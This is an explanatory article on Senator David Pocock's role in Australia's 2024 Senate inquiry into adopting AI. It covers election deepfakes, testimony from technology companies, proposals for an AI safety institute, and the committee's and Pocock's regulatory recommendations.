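# David Pocock and the 2024 Australian Senate Inquiry into Adopting Artificial Intelligence

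## What was the committee, and what part did Pocock have in it?

The Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was a temporary committee of the Australian Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament. Between March and November 2024, its six members inquired into what the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) meant for Australia. They reported twice, first on elections and then on regulation, industry, work and the environment. David Pocock was one of three senators who sponsored the motion to create the committee. He served on it, questioned its witnesses, and attached his own comments and recommendations to both reports.

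Pocock is an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra and its surroundings. He captained the Australian rugby union team before entering politics and won his seat in May 2022. The Labor government that took office that month had no Senate majority, so whenever the opposition voted against a measure, Labor needed the Greens and some of the crossbench (minor-party and independent senators) to pass it.

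A house of parliament sets up a select committee to look into one subject, and the committee ends once it has reported. The Senate gave this one the usual powers to call for witnesses and documents, sit in public or in private, travel, and make interim recommendations. A witness who does not answer a question at a hearing can take it "on notice" and reply in writing, and senators can send more questions in writing afterwards. A select committee cannot make law, and the government does not have to follow its recommendations. Ministers took sixteen months to reply, tabling the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026) on 1 April 2026.

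### How the Senate set it up

The opposition made the first proposal for an AI inquiry in 2024. On 26 February, James McGrath, a Queensland senator in the Coalition of Liberals and Nationals, gave notice of a motion for a joint select committee, with members from both houses. According to the Australian Senate's *Procedural Information Bulletin No. 380* (2024), he later withdrew it and on 18 March gave notice of a new motion for a Senate committee of eight members with an opposition chair.

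Other records do not quite fit that account. James McGrath complained in a media release, *Labor Greens reject inquiry into artificial intelligence*, that Labor and the Greens had voted down a joint committee. David Pocock's *Voting Record* (2024) also lists a joint committee motion from McGrath on 18 March and shows Pocock as abstaining, with no reason given. A vote of some kind seems to have taken place, and Pocock did not support McGrath in it.

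Eight days later, on 26 March, the Labor senator Anne Urquhart moved a different motion "at the request of Senator Ayres, Senator Shoebridge and Senator David Pocock", according to Hansard, the official transcript of the Australian Senate (2024). Tim Ayres was a Labor senator from New South Wales who became the minister responsible for AI policy in 2025. David Shoebridge was a Greens senator from the same state.

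McGrath tried to amend the motion so that the committee would examine national security risks, including cyber security and disinformation, along with "any related matters", and the opposition would have the deputy chair. The Senate rejected his amendment by 31 votes to 28, then passed the motion by 33 to 26. Pocock voted with Labor and the Greens both times. The counts differ because two Tasmanian crossbenchers, Jacqui Lambie and Tammy Tyrrell, voted for McGrath's amendment and, when it failed, voted for the committee anyway. Had Pocock switched sides on the amendment, it would still have lost by one vote.

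Between the two votes, McGrath used a one-minute speech to accuse Labor, the Greens and Pocock, by name, of bringing party politics into a subject the Coalition had tried to keep non-partisan. The President of the Senate told him to withdraw his remarks, and he did. McGrath had some grounds for complaint, since the new arrangement gave the opposition neither of the leading posts. His own version would have given the Coalition the chair.

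The technology column at SmartCompany, a business news site, said the three sponsors had "spearheaded" the committee. Pocock made a more modest claim while campaigning for a ban on AI in election material, when he referred to "a senate inquiry that I helped initiate" (Barton, *Senator renews calls for AI ban in election campaigning*). Hansard supports his claim but does not show which of the three drafted the terms or who brought the others in.

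### What the committee had to examine

The resolution listed seven terms of reference:

- trends and opportunities in AI, particularly generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or code;
- risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error;
- other countries' approaches to reducing the risks;
- uses that could benefit citizens, the environment or economic growth, for example in health and climate management;
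- ways to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia;
- threats from generative AI to democracy and to trust in institutions;
- the environmental impacts of AI and ways to limit them.

The interim report covered only the sixth of these. None of the items mentions the dangers that the most capable models might pose, such as helping people build weapons or escaping human control, but the item on risks and harms was broad enough to admit evidence about them. *Introduction and background* (Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, 2024), the first chapter of the final report, defines "frontier AI models" as general-purpose systems that "could severely threaten public safety and global security".

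### Members and votes

The Senate reserved two seats for the government, two for the opposition, one for the Greens and one for the minor parties and independents, which Pocock took. The members were appointed on 27 March, and the chair and deputy chair were elected the next day (Senate Committee Office, 2024). The full list below is from the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Members* page.

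| Senator | Party | State or territory | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Sheldon | Labor | New South Wales | Chair |
| David Shoebridge | Greens | New South Wales | Deputy chair |
| Fatima Payman | Labor | Western Australia | Member until 4 July 2024 |
| Lisa Darmanin | Labor | Victoria | Member from 4 July 2024 |
| James McGrath | Liberal National Party | Queensland | Member |
| Linda Reynolds | Liberal | Western Australia | Member |
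| David Pocock | Independent | Australian Capital Territory | Member |
| Varun Ghosh | Labor | Western Australia | Participating member |

A participating member can join in hearings and private deliberations but cannot vote. The committee had six voting members, and the chair, a Labor senator, had a second, casting vote in a tie. Labor's two senators therefore needed one ally, Pocock or Shoebridge, to win a vote against the other three.

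Four of the six senators objected to the interim report, at least in print, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election*. Pocock and Shoebridge wanted restrictions on deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings of people saying or doing what they never did) before the next election, while the two Coalition senators warned against rushing.

### The timetable

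The committee asked for written submissions by 10 May 2024 and eventually received 245 public ones. It held six public hearings, one in Sydney on 21 May and the others in Canberra on 20 May, 16 July, 17 July, 16 August and 11 September.

On 17 September, the Senate extended the committee's deadline from 19 September to 26 November so that the committee could see how generative AI affected the United States election of 5 November. In its final report, the committee concluded that AI appeared to have had no significant effect on the election, though it noted a good deal of disinformation made by other means, some of it Russian.

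The interim report appeared in October 2024, before the American election. The final report lists the interim report's tabling date as 10 October 2023, which must be a misprint for 2024, since the committee did not exist in 2023. FBC News (2024), a Fijian broadcaster, published a news agency story on the interim report on 11 October 2024. The final report followed on 26 November, which Pocock noted was in the last sitting week of the year and possibly of the parliamentary term.

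### Additional comments and dissenting reports

Senators who are unhappy with a committee's report can attach their own statement. They write a dissenting report when they disagree with the majority. Senators who write additional comments usually accept all or much of the report but ask for something more. Neither kind of statement binds the government or represents the view of the committee as a whole.

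Pocock wrote additional comments on both the interim and final reports. In the first *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, he argued for mandatory codes where the majority had settled for voluntary ones. In the second, which has the same title, Pocock (2024) supported all the chair's recommendations but thought that some should "go further, faster". The Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds dissented from the final report, responding to its recommendations in *Dissenting report*.

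Press coverage has confused additional comments with dissenting reports. Dudley-Nicholson called Shoebridge's statement on the interim report a dissenting report, though the Australian Greens had given it the milder heading "Additional comments". In the government's 2026 response, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed recommendations from Pocock's and the Greens' additional comments alongside the committee's own, and noted that the Coalition had offered no alternative recommendations.

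### The government's own plans for AI

While the committee sat, the government was already designing its own AI rules. It had consulted the public in 2023 on "safe and responsible AI" and received more than 500 submissions. It published its interim response on 17 January 2024, ten weeks before the Senate created the committee. *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, a summary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, reports that the government found existing laws did not deal adequately with the risks of AI and would regulate instead of relying on voluntary commitments alone. It had not decided whether to amend existing laws or take another approach. A group of 12 outside experts began meeting in February to advise on the options, according to GovTech Review's *Government announces AI expert group*.

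On 5 September 2024, six days before the committee's last hearing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published two documents. The first, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, was a set of ten "guardrails" that any organisation could adopt, whatever the level of risk in its use of AI. The second, a proposals paper titled *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), proposed making ten very similar guardrails compulsory in high-risk settings. Newcomb, Horder and colleagues (2024) explained in *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* that the duties would fall on organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI systems. If a bank bought a model to screen loan applicants, for example, the bank would be the deployer and the company that built the model would be the developer.

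The paper proposed two ways to classify AI as high-risk. Under the first, regulators would weigh how badly and how widely a particular use of AI could harm people's rights, health, safety or legal position, or society at large. The second covered advanced general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because nobody can list all their uses in advance.

Organisations caught by either route would have had to:

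1. set up and publish an accountability process, with someone responsible for compliance;
2. run a risk management process;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and step in;
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI, with AI-made content or with a decision that AI helped to make;
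7. give people affected by a system a way to challenge its use or its results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that would let outsiders check compliance;
10. undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check that they had met the other nine.

The two documents differ in content mainly in the last item. The tenth guardrail in the voluntary standard is for organisations to consult the people their systems affect, and the standard includes no certification. The larger difference was that companies could ignore the standard without penalty, which is why Pocock kept pressing for legislation after it came out.

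The department offered three options for giving the guardrails legal force: write them into existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law and amend other laws to match, or pass a single Australian AI Act similar to the European Union's. Consultation closed on 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024, *Taking responsibility*). There was still no bill when the committee finished in late November, and Pocock's first recommendation in his comments on the final report was to introduce one.

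## What did Pocock ask the witnesses, and what did he learn?

### Deepfakes and the Electoral Commissioner

At the committee's first hearing, in Canberra on 20 May 2024, Pocock questioned Tom Rogers, the head of the Australian Electoral Commission, which runs federal elections. Rogers had already told senators, in the commission's *Opening Statement* (2024), that the commission had neither the legal powers nor the technical means to deter, detect or deal with false AI content about how an election works. He said deceptive AI content had already appeared in elections in Pakistan, the United States, Indonesia and India.

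Pocock mentioned the American robocalls (automated phone calls) that had used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden, and asked how likely Australia was to see something similar. Rogers expected such tactics at the next federal election and did not think Australia would be "immune", according to The Guardian's *AEC warns it doesn’t have power to deter AI-generated political misinformation* (2024). When Pocock and Shoebridge pressed him on deepfakes in election material, he answered that it was happening "at an accelerated rate". Pocock later quoted this remark from Hansard in his comments on the final report.

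Pocock also suggested banning all AI content in elections, but Rogers disagreed. He said some uses were lawful, and InDaily's *AI warning for next federal election* (2024) gives his example of translating campaign messages into other languages. He thought a blanket ban would be impractical and very hard to enforce. He preferred compulsory watermarks on AI-made election material, a national digital literacy campaign and stronger codes for technology companies. Parties and candidates could also sign a voluntary code of conduct, which would need no legislation.

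Pocock was not neutral on this point. The Canberra Times reported that by the day of the hearing, he and Kate Chaney, the independent member for Curtin in Western Australia, had written to two ministers asking for a ban on AI-generated material in election campaigns. Chaney's *Democracy at risk call to ban generative AI election material* (2024) describes him as alarmed by Rogers's evidence that no substantial legislation was likely before the election. In November, Pocock recommended a ban and quoted Rogers on the weakness of the law, but left out the commissioner's objection to a blanket ban.

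### When a deepfake is lawful

The weakness lies in two sections of the *Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918*. Section 321D, which Rogers shortened to "section 321" at the hearing, requires election material to carry an authorisation stating who is responsible for it. The Australian Electoral Commission's *AEC Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) describes this as the main legal control on election communications. Section 329 makes it an offence to publish material during an election period that is likely to mislead a voter "in relation to the casting of a vote". Courts have read those words to cover only the mechanics of voting, not a voter's beliefs about candidates or their policies.

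One senator, whom The Canberra Times does not name, asked Rogers how these rules would apply to a hypothetical case. On the eve of an election, voters in marginal seats receive a barrage of robocalls. The calls use a voice indistinguishable from that of Peter Dutton, then the opposition leader, to spread malicious lies about the Coalition's policies. Rogers said the calls would not breach the Act if someone had properly authorised them.

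If each call carries the required authorisation, it satisfies section 321D, which covers who is responsible for a message but not whether the voice is real. Section 329 does not apply either, because the lie is about Coalition policy and a voter who believes it still knows how, when and where to vote. Dutton could seek an injunction himself or sue over the use of his voice, but he would have only hours before the polls opened.

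Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the cloned voice gave the wrong date for polling day, the call could be an offence under section 329. If the caller left out the authorisation, the call would breach section 321D, though the commission would still have to find the caller, who might be overseas. The Act does not require anyone to label AI-generated material, so the commission also depends on other people to identify it.

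Rogers did not ask for the power to close this gap himself. According to *Impacts of AI on democracy*, the chapter on elections in the Australian Senate's interim report, he saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality" if the commission had to judge the truth of political claims. He was willing to deal only with false information about the act of voting. Any ban of the kind Pocock wanted would have needed an enforcer, and the AEC, the obvious candidate, did not want the role.

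South Korea's experience was some evidence that enforcement was possible. The country had banned deepfakes in election campaigning for the 90 days before its April 2024 election, and its election commission reportedly found 388 breaches. Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney told senators that the Koreans had changed the law, given the regulator the resources to enforce it and worked closely with social media companies to remove material quickly. But the Korean ban covered deepfakes, a much smaller category than all AI content, so it does not fully answer Rogers's objection.

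Rogers took two of Pocock's questions on notice, one about the transparency of social media advertising and the other about the commission's contact with the industry department over AI. The committee received both answers on 11 June, according to the Australian Senate's *Additional Documents*, which lists the written answers.

### Google and the voice on the call

Amazon, Google and Microsoft appeared on 16 August. Lucinda Longcroft, Google's director of government affairs and public policy for Australia and New Zealand, was giving evidence by teleconference when a male American voice cut in with "Let's explore responsible AI across the life cycle". *AI Chatbot Interrupts Google Executives at Senate Hearing* (Swan, 2024) reported that Longcroft quickly joked about it. Pocock asked her, "Is AI helping you on this call?"

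She said it was not. The voice belonged to Google's assistant, which she had enabled on her device and had responded to the conversation. Jones's *Google rep denies using AI for live Senate responses* records that Pocock later asked whether AI had helped her gather information for her answers. Longcroft did not directly deny it, replying that AI was embedded in all of Google's tools and so was helping "all Australians" who used them to find information. Swan quotes a firmer denial, in which she said she could "categorically state" that AI had played no part in her answers. When she listed many regulators and advisory groups that Google worked with, Pocock asked whether the list was off the top of her head, and she said it was.

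Sheldon asked Google for a transcript of the assistant's prompts. The committee's list has no separate entry for one, though Google could have included it among its other answers. Nothing in the published accounts contradicts Longcroft, and the incident is better evidence of how little the senators trusted Google by then than of how the company prepared its testimony.

Pocock's questions about Google's market power had more substance. Earlier that month, a United States court had ruled that the company's search business was an illegal monopoly, and publishers and start-ups feared that Google would come to dominate AI in the same way. Sheldon had asked Longcroft several times whether Google was dominant in Australia, and she would only say that its search engine was "popular". Pocock then read out figures showing that 93.97 per cent of Australian searches went through Google and 4.45 per cent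 through Microsoft's Bing. He asked why Google would not acknowledge "a plain fact".

Pocock got the market share on the record, but not the admission he wanted. Longcroft accepted the figures but disputed what they measured. She argued that people look for things online in many ways, and Startup Daily's *‘Who, moi?’ Australian Google exec denies the tech giant dominates search* gives her example of children who might use Google to find a party venue but go to Amazon for trainers. She also said that Google would appeal against the American ruling. The planned appeal gave the company an obvious reason to avoid the word "dominant" before a parliamentary committee.

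### When did Meta appear?

The sources disagree about when Meta gave evidence. On the morning of 16 August, Regan (2024) reported in *Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to front Senate AI inquiry* that all four companies were due to appear that day. The committee's list of written answers also records that four senators questioned Meta at a hearing on 16 August.

Both are almost certainly wrong. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee's final report, lists Meta as the only witness at the 11 September hearing and does not list it for 16 August. Press reports after the August hearing mention only Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Pocock's written questions to Meta are dated 12 September, which fits a hearing the day before.

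### How open were the companies?

Pocock sent written questions to Google and Amazon on 20 August, four days after they appeared. Both replied on 6 September, when Google also answered questions from Pocock that it had taken on notice at the hearing. Meta answered his written questions on 18 September, six days after he sent them. The Senate filed all these replies under the heading "various answers", which does not indicate how complete they were.

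In his comments on the final report, written after all those replies, Pocock said Google, Meta and Amazon had "lacked transparency" and had not been forthcoming in response to senators' questions. He accused multinational technology companies of treating governments with "disdain". McGrath and Reynolds, who opposed much of the report, also criticised the three companies for being opaque and called on AI developers to be open about their use of copyrighted works in large language models. Pocock also wanted disclosure of the sources of training data and more transparency about algorithms.

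This complaint had support across party lines, so it is harder to dismiss as one senator's irritation. But Pocock did not say which questions the companies had dodged or what reasons they gave, so readers cannot judge from his comments whether a particular refusal was fair.

Some of the evidence from the hearings supports him. Amazon's executives could not say how many recordings from Alexa speakers the company kept and used to train AI. Sheldon asked why Amazon's audiobook company, Audible, was exploring AI-generated voices, which voice actors feared would take their work. Matt Levey, Amazon's head of public policy for Australia and New Zealand, replied that his "understanding" was that Audible was approaching the matter thoughtfully and that some publishers might prefer the technology. Sheldon said the answer "defied belief".

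On other subjects the companies gave usable answers, many of which the Australian Senate set out in the interim report:

- Google said that it was committed to embedding watermarks in AI content from its products, that election advertisers had to disclose AI-made or digitally altered material, and that its Gemini chatbot declined some questions about elections. It also acknowledged that identifying AI content within its products relied on context or information from creators rather than on watermarks.
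- Amazon said that images from its Titan generator carried watermarks but that its work on the technology was "incomplete". It also told senators that it did not use AI to monitor workers in Australia.
- Meta said that it might add a visible label to content that carried a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter, and that some political advertisements had to disclose their use of AI.

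Amazon and Google both admitted to limits in their safeguards, which suggests they were willing to disclose something. The three companies also account for 14 of the 59 written answers listed by the committee, although a long reply can still avoid the question. They seem to have been more willing to describe their policies than to reveal what they had used to train their models or to accept an unwelcome description of their market position.

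The criticism did not extend to Microsoft, although its executives had also faced awkward questions on 16 August. Steven Worrall, who led the company in Australia, conceded that AI models used far more power than earlier cloud services.

### The case for a safety institute

Later the same day, Pocock heard from Greg Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors Policy, a charity that develops and promotes policies on long-term problems, including AI safety. Sadler also spoke for Australians for AI Safety, a campaign whose joint submission had the support of more than 40 experts. He gave evidence alongside Soroush Pour, whose company, Harmony Intelligence, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities.

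Australia already had a National AI Centre, but Sadler pointed out that its job was to encourage businesses to adopt AI, which could compete with a concern for safety. He wanted a separate institute "on the UK model" to focus on the risks of next-generation models. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* lists three proposed tasks for the institute: evaluating advanced systems, driving research into their safety and working with similar bodies abroad. Australia had also signed an international declaration in Seoul that May, in which governments pledged to create or expand such institutes. The industry minister, Ed Husic, had not said how Australia would act on the declaration.

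Pocock was receptive. He worried that Husic kept setting up temporary groups of advisers without creating anything permanent. After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, he said, "That seems very doable to me", according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024). He asked Sadler and Pour for more on funding and structure, and their joint written answer reached the committee on 29 August. Three months later he quoted Sadler to support his own call for a national AI safety centre.

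The account of this exchange comes from Sadler's campaign, and some of the institute's supporters had a commercial interest in it. Pour told senators that an institute would help create "a powerful new export industry", which would have included his company. Lee Hickin of Microsoft also supported an institute and argued that Australia should join the growing international network of them. Neither man's interest makes the argument for an institute wrong. Sadler's point about the National AI Centre does not depend on who would profit, because a body set up to promote a technology is badly placed to warn people against it.

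### Questions to officials and researchers

On 21 May, in Sydney, Pocock asked Professor Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney about the cost of an Australian foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt for their own products. Such a model would give Australia an alternative to the American companies that later frustrated the committee, but only if the country could afford to build it. Davis took the question on notice and replied on 26 June. The day before, Pocock and McGrath had both raised the technology behind large language models with CSIRO, the national science agency. The committee's final report discussed the cost and risks of a home-grown model in a chapter on developing the Australian industry.

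Pocock raised the European Union's AI Act with the industry department on 16 August, the month it came into force. The Act treats AI systems intended to influence elections or voters as high-risk, so it was directly relevant to what he had asked Rogers. The department answered on 11 September, about a week after the government released its own proposals for mandatory guardrails. The Attorney-General's Department answered his question about banning or criminalising deepfakes in elections the same day. The committee also held its last hearing that day, with Meta as the only witness, so senators had no further chance to question either department in public about its answer.

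Of the 59 entries in the committee's document list, 19 are answers to questions from Pocock, including two to questions he shared with another senator.

| Who answered | Subject of Pocock's questions | Received in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Per Capita's Centre for the Public Square | Identifying and regulating AI content | 6 June |
| Australian Electoral Commission | Social media advertising; contact with the industry department (two answers) | 11 June |
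| CSIRO | Technology for large language models, with McGrath | 17 June |
| Nicholas Davis | Cost of an Australian foundation model | 26 June |
| Australian Securities and Investments Commission | Its own trial of AI, with Shoebridge | 5 July |
| Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence | Regulating deepfakes; funding and structure of a safety institute (two answers) | 29 August |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Cost of a Microsoft Copilot trial; its part in Amica, a tool for family disputes (two answers) | 4 and 6 September |
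| Google | Various (two answers) | 6 September |
| Amazon | Various | 6 September |
| Industry department | EU AI Act; the National AI Centre's consultation list (two answers) | 11 September |
| Attorney-General's Department | Election deepfakes; whom it consulted on privacy reform (three answers) | 11 and 30 September |
| Meta | Various | 18 September |

Only Shoebridge has his name on more entries than Pocock. Shoebridge has 22 and Sheldon has 12. None of Pocock's entries come from the two July hearings, where the witnesses included voice actors, doctors and nurses, but the list leaves out questions that witnesses answered on the spot.

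These numbers don't measure Pocock's influence, but the interim report quoted the answer to at least one of his questions. He had asked Per Capita, a think tank, about identifying and regulating AI content. It replied in writing that existing rules on election material were "insufficient in tackling AI misinformation" and that strong restrictions should apply around elections. The committee still recommended voluntary codes for the coming election.

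## What did the committee recommend, and where did Pocock want more?

### The interim report on elections

Voluntary codes came first among the five recommendations in the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Interim report* (2024). The committee asked the government to:

- introduce voluntary codes on "watermarking and credentialling" AI content before the next federal election;
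- review the options for regulating political deepfakes, including mandatory codes for AI developers and platforms and bans during election periods, in time to legislate before the election after next;
- make sure that any such laws fitted with the planned guardrails, a bill on online misinformation and proposed laws on truth in political advertising;
- apply the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI to systems used in elections and politics;
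- look at ways to improve the public's understanding of AI, and that of parliamentarians and officials.

A watermark is a signal, either visible or readable only by software, that identifies content as AI-made. Credentials are details attached to a file, such as who made it, when and with what tools. Both depend on the creator's cooperation, since someone who wants to deceive voters can remove a watermark or use a tool that doesn't add one.

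The committee knew about these limits. According to the Australian Senate's interim report, it was "unconvinced" that voluntary codes would work well enough in the end, and it expected regulation to be important later. But it thought there was probably too little time to design, consult on and pass a law before the 2025 election. The deadline for legislation was the next election after that, which Information Age's *Misinformation in federal election a near certainty* dated to 2028 and Dudley-Nicholson to 2029. The correct year is 2028, because a House of Representatives lasts at most three years.

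In his additional comments, Pocock made four recommendations of his own:

1. ban "any generative AI content" in election material before the next election, in particular deepfake videos and voice clones;
2. develop mandatory codes for generative AI in elections, review the ban, and settle rules on transparency and disclosure before the election after next;
3. pass a law on truth in political advertising, starting from the Stop the Lies Bill 2023 of Zali Steggall, the independent member for Warringah in Sydney;
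4. amend the Privacy Act so that political parties must disclose where they collect personal data, how they will use it and whether it could train AI models.

Pocock and the committee disagreed mainly about when to legislate on deepfakes. The committee wanted the government to study the options before legislating, but Pocock wanted parliament to impose a ban first and study the options while the ban was in force.

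### The case for a temporary ban

Pocock acknowledged that faked images were not new, citing the 1934 Loch Ness monster photographs and airbrushed pictures of Mussolini and Stalin. But he argued that those had taken time and skill to make, while anyone could now produce a realistic fake almost instantly, and platforms would spread it using secret algorithms. He said Australia had held 47 federal elections without generative AI and could "hold one more" while parliament worked out proper rules.

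Most of his case rests on that last point. If parties can campaign without generative AI, a ban for one election would hinder them little. But a convincing fake released at the wrong moment could do harm that nobody has time to repair. Andrew Ray, whose law journal article the committee quoted, had pointed out that Australians increasingly vote before election day. If a deepfake were released during early voting, a politician could struggle to answer it before people cast their ballots.

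Pocock had already tried to show how easy the fakes were to make. On 7 September 2024, about a month before the interim report, he posted two deepfakes on social media. *Pocock makes deepfakes of PM and Dutton* (Johnson, 2024) describes both. In one, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese stands in a courtyard at Parliament House and announces that his government will phase in a total ban on gambling advertising over three years. In the other, Dutton appears in the Coalition's party room and promises its full support.

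Barton reported that Pocock told viewers the videos were fake and that no law prevented anyone from making them. Johnson found some of the speech slightly jarring but thought the videos would convince many voters. Pocock called them low-budget and warned that people with worse intentions could make better ones. In his media release *Time running out to protect our democracy from lies and AI*, he pointed out that parliament had only five sitting weeks left that year. The office of Don Farrell, the minister responsible for electoral law, replied that the technology was "not going away" and that the government was considering the electoral commission's advice.

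The videos were good evidence that a senator's office could make a passable deepfake cheaply, but Pocock did not test whether deepfakes change votes. According to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), even cautionary examples like his create uncertainty and may erode trust. Pocock labelled his videos clearly, but other people can copy a clip without the explanation.

Pocock cited South Korea's 90-day ban as his legal precedent. He wrote that Edward Santow, Per Capita and Reset.Tech, a group concerned with regulating digital platforms, had supported the Korean approach. The part of the interim report he relied on shows less support than he claimed. Reset.Tech suggested requiring AI platforms to prevent deepfakes of parliamentary candidates. Santow described Korean enforcement and Per Capita gave a written answer, but neither is quoted there endorsing a ban on all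 generative AI. Such a ban would also have gone well beyond the Korean law.

### The objections to a total ban

Pocock's wording would have covered much more than forged speeches. A candidate would have broken the law by having a chatbot draft a leaflet, or by using AI to translate one, which Rogers had defended. Researchers at RMIT University told the committee that AI could help voters understand policies and legislation, but a party could not have offered a chatbot for that purpose if its answers counted as election material. Pocock proposed no exemption for parody or satire. A candidate who repeated Pocock's demonstration during a campaign, to attack a rival's failure to regulate deepfakes, would arguably have broken the law he proposed.

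There was also a constitutional problem, because Australian courts have found an implied freedom of political communication in the Constitution that limits the laws parliament can make. Ray argued that rules on disinformation should therefore be proportionate and tailored to the threat. Unlike a ban on forged videos of candidates, a ban on accurate translations is not closely tied to the harm of deceiving voters, so the widest part of Pocock's proposal would probably have been the hardest to defend in court, even for a single election.

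In their comments on the interim report, the Australian Greens proposed a narrower ban. It would have outlawed "unauthorised AI-generated videos of candidates" from the issue of the election writs, which formally start a campaign, until the day after the vote. It would have exempted parody, satire, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings, and expired when the new parliament began. The Greens had proposed this to the committee as an amendment to the report, without success.

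The Greens' version addresses most of the objections about harmless uses and free speech, but it mentions only videos, so it might not have covered robocalls in a cloned voice, which Pocock expressly included. It would also work only if "unauthorised" meant made without the candidate's consent. If the word referred to the Electoral Act's authorisation rule, a deepfake of Dutton that complied with that rule would have stayed legal, which was the problem the Greens wanted to solve. A ban on deepfake videos and voice clones with the Greens' exemptions would have been easier to defend than either proposal.

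The Coalition senators wanted no ban before the election. In their dissent from the interim report, McGrath and Reynolds refused to support "any rushed legislative response to fit political timelines", especially one that restricted speech. They warned that hasty regulation could mean "the cure will be worse than the disease". They did not oppose voluntary codes in principle but wanted to see how the different rules in American states worked in the November election. They strongly opposed laws on truth in political advertising because they thought the public, not officials, should separate truth from opinion and falsehood.

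Their free-speech argument is stronger against Pocock's truth-in-advertising law than against a ban on deepfakes. People can reasonably disagree about whether a party's claim about its rival's tax policy is false, but whether Dutton spoke the words in a recording is a question of fact. Still, Pocock's advertising proposal had precedents, since South Australia and his own territory already had laws against false political advertisements.

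He also had good reason to want both laws, because a ban on AI content would not stop selective editing, which needs no AI. According to UTS, critics accused Labor early in 2025 of using edited clips from an old video to misrepresent Dutton's position on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

### One law for high-risk AI

The committee made 13 recommendations in its final report and reaffirmed its five interim ones. The first three of the 13 formed a single scheme for the planned guardrails.

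First, the committee recommended a single new law for high-risk uses of AI across the economy, the third of the government's three options. It decided against relying only on amendments to existing laws in each sector, because the rules could become inconsistent and leave some rights unprotected. Parliament would also have to keep updating many laws as the technology changed. The committee admitted that a separate law might duplicate existing duties but thought the benefits outweighed that drawback, according to the Australian Senate's final report.

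The new law would define high-risk uses by general principles and an explicitly incomplete list of examples. The principles could cover dangerous new uses missing from the list, and the examples could help businesses tell whether the law applied to them. The list would include general-purpose AI models. AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’* explained that this would make AI tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI high-risk.

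If an employer used AI to rank job applications, a regulator applying the principles would ask how badly and how widely the tool could harm people. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted in its proposals paper that some résumé-screening tools had discriminated by sex or ethnicity and that applicants could see little of how the tools worked. A tool that repeated such a bias across thousands of applications would probably be high-risk, but there would be no need to argue the point if the list named recruitment.

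Suppose a letting agency adapts the tool to rank would-be tenants, and the list does not mention housing. The regulator could still apply the principles because the list is deliberately incomplete. Under a closed list, the agency would owe no special duties until someone amended the law.

If the tool runs on a large language model, the model's developer would also have to meet the guardrails, even if the employer used the model only to write a staff newsletter. The committee put models on a list of uses, although a model is not a use, and did not explain what the employer would have to do in that case.

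*Responsible use of AI*, a summary by the law firm MinterEllison, explains that the government had asked whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models or only to those that showed signs of risk. The committee's wording does not distinguish between models. The committee argued that companies rich enough to build them could afford to comply, which is plausible for Google or Meta. But the department's definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts a model, so a small start-up might have faced the same duties.

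The other ten recommendations covered five subjects:

- more support for AI capability within Australia;
- protection for workers, by treating AI that affects rights at work as high-risk, applying health and safety law to it and consulting workers and employers on further rules;
- creative work, where the committee wanted developers to disclose and pay for the copyrighted material they train on, and the government to consult on paying creators when companies sell AI output based on their work;
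- automated decisions, including a right to ask how they are made and a legal framework for their use in government services, as the royal commission into Robodebt, a discredited automated welfare-debt scheme, had recommended;
- a coordinated approach to the growth of AI infrastructure.

### Pocock's "further, faster"

Pocock backed all of the Chair's recommendations, and his own four were a mixture of earlier deadlines and new measures.

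Pocock first asked the government to prioritise introducing guardrails legislation "in the next sitting period", whereas the committee had set no date. He argued that growing uptake of AI made the matter urgent, and consultation on the guardrails had already closed. But in what might be the parliament's last sitting week, he had also endorsed a new law for the whole economy, which was probably the hardest of the government's options to draft.

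He next wanted parliament to add a ban on AI to the Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024, which the government had already introduced. As drafted, the bill would only have required a notice on election material "substantially or entirely created or modified using digital technology". The ban was also broader than his October proposal, which covered generative AI and came with a promise of review. The new one would have banned "the use of artificial intelligence" in electoral matter and had no end date.

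Pocock's third recommendation was a national AI safety centre, funded in the next federal budget. The committee had noted calls from Sadler and others for a safety institute but did not recommend one. Pocock did not say how much funding the centre should get or whether companies would have to let it test their models.

Pocock's last recommendation was an urgent bill to strengthen the Copyright Act's prohibitions on infringement and clarify how the Act applies to generative AI. He also wanted the government to fund a copyright register and more enforcement. He drew on submissions from bodies representing authors, musicians and record companies. The Music Council of Australia thought a register would help identify infringing content. The register could show who owned a song, but not whether a company had trained a model on it, so creators would still have needed the disclosure rules that the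 committee recommended.

One of Pocock's complaints about the government was mistaken. He recalled that the interim report's first recommendation was for voluntary codes on labelling AI content, then objected that "no such legislation has been introduced". Voluntary codes do not need legislation. He could have complained instead that the government had produced no codes. The government bill he wanted to amend did include a labelling requirement for election material.

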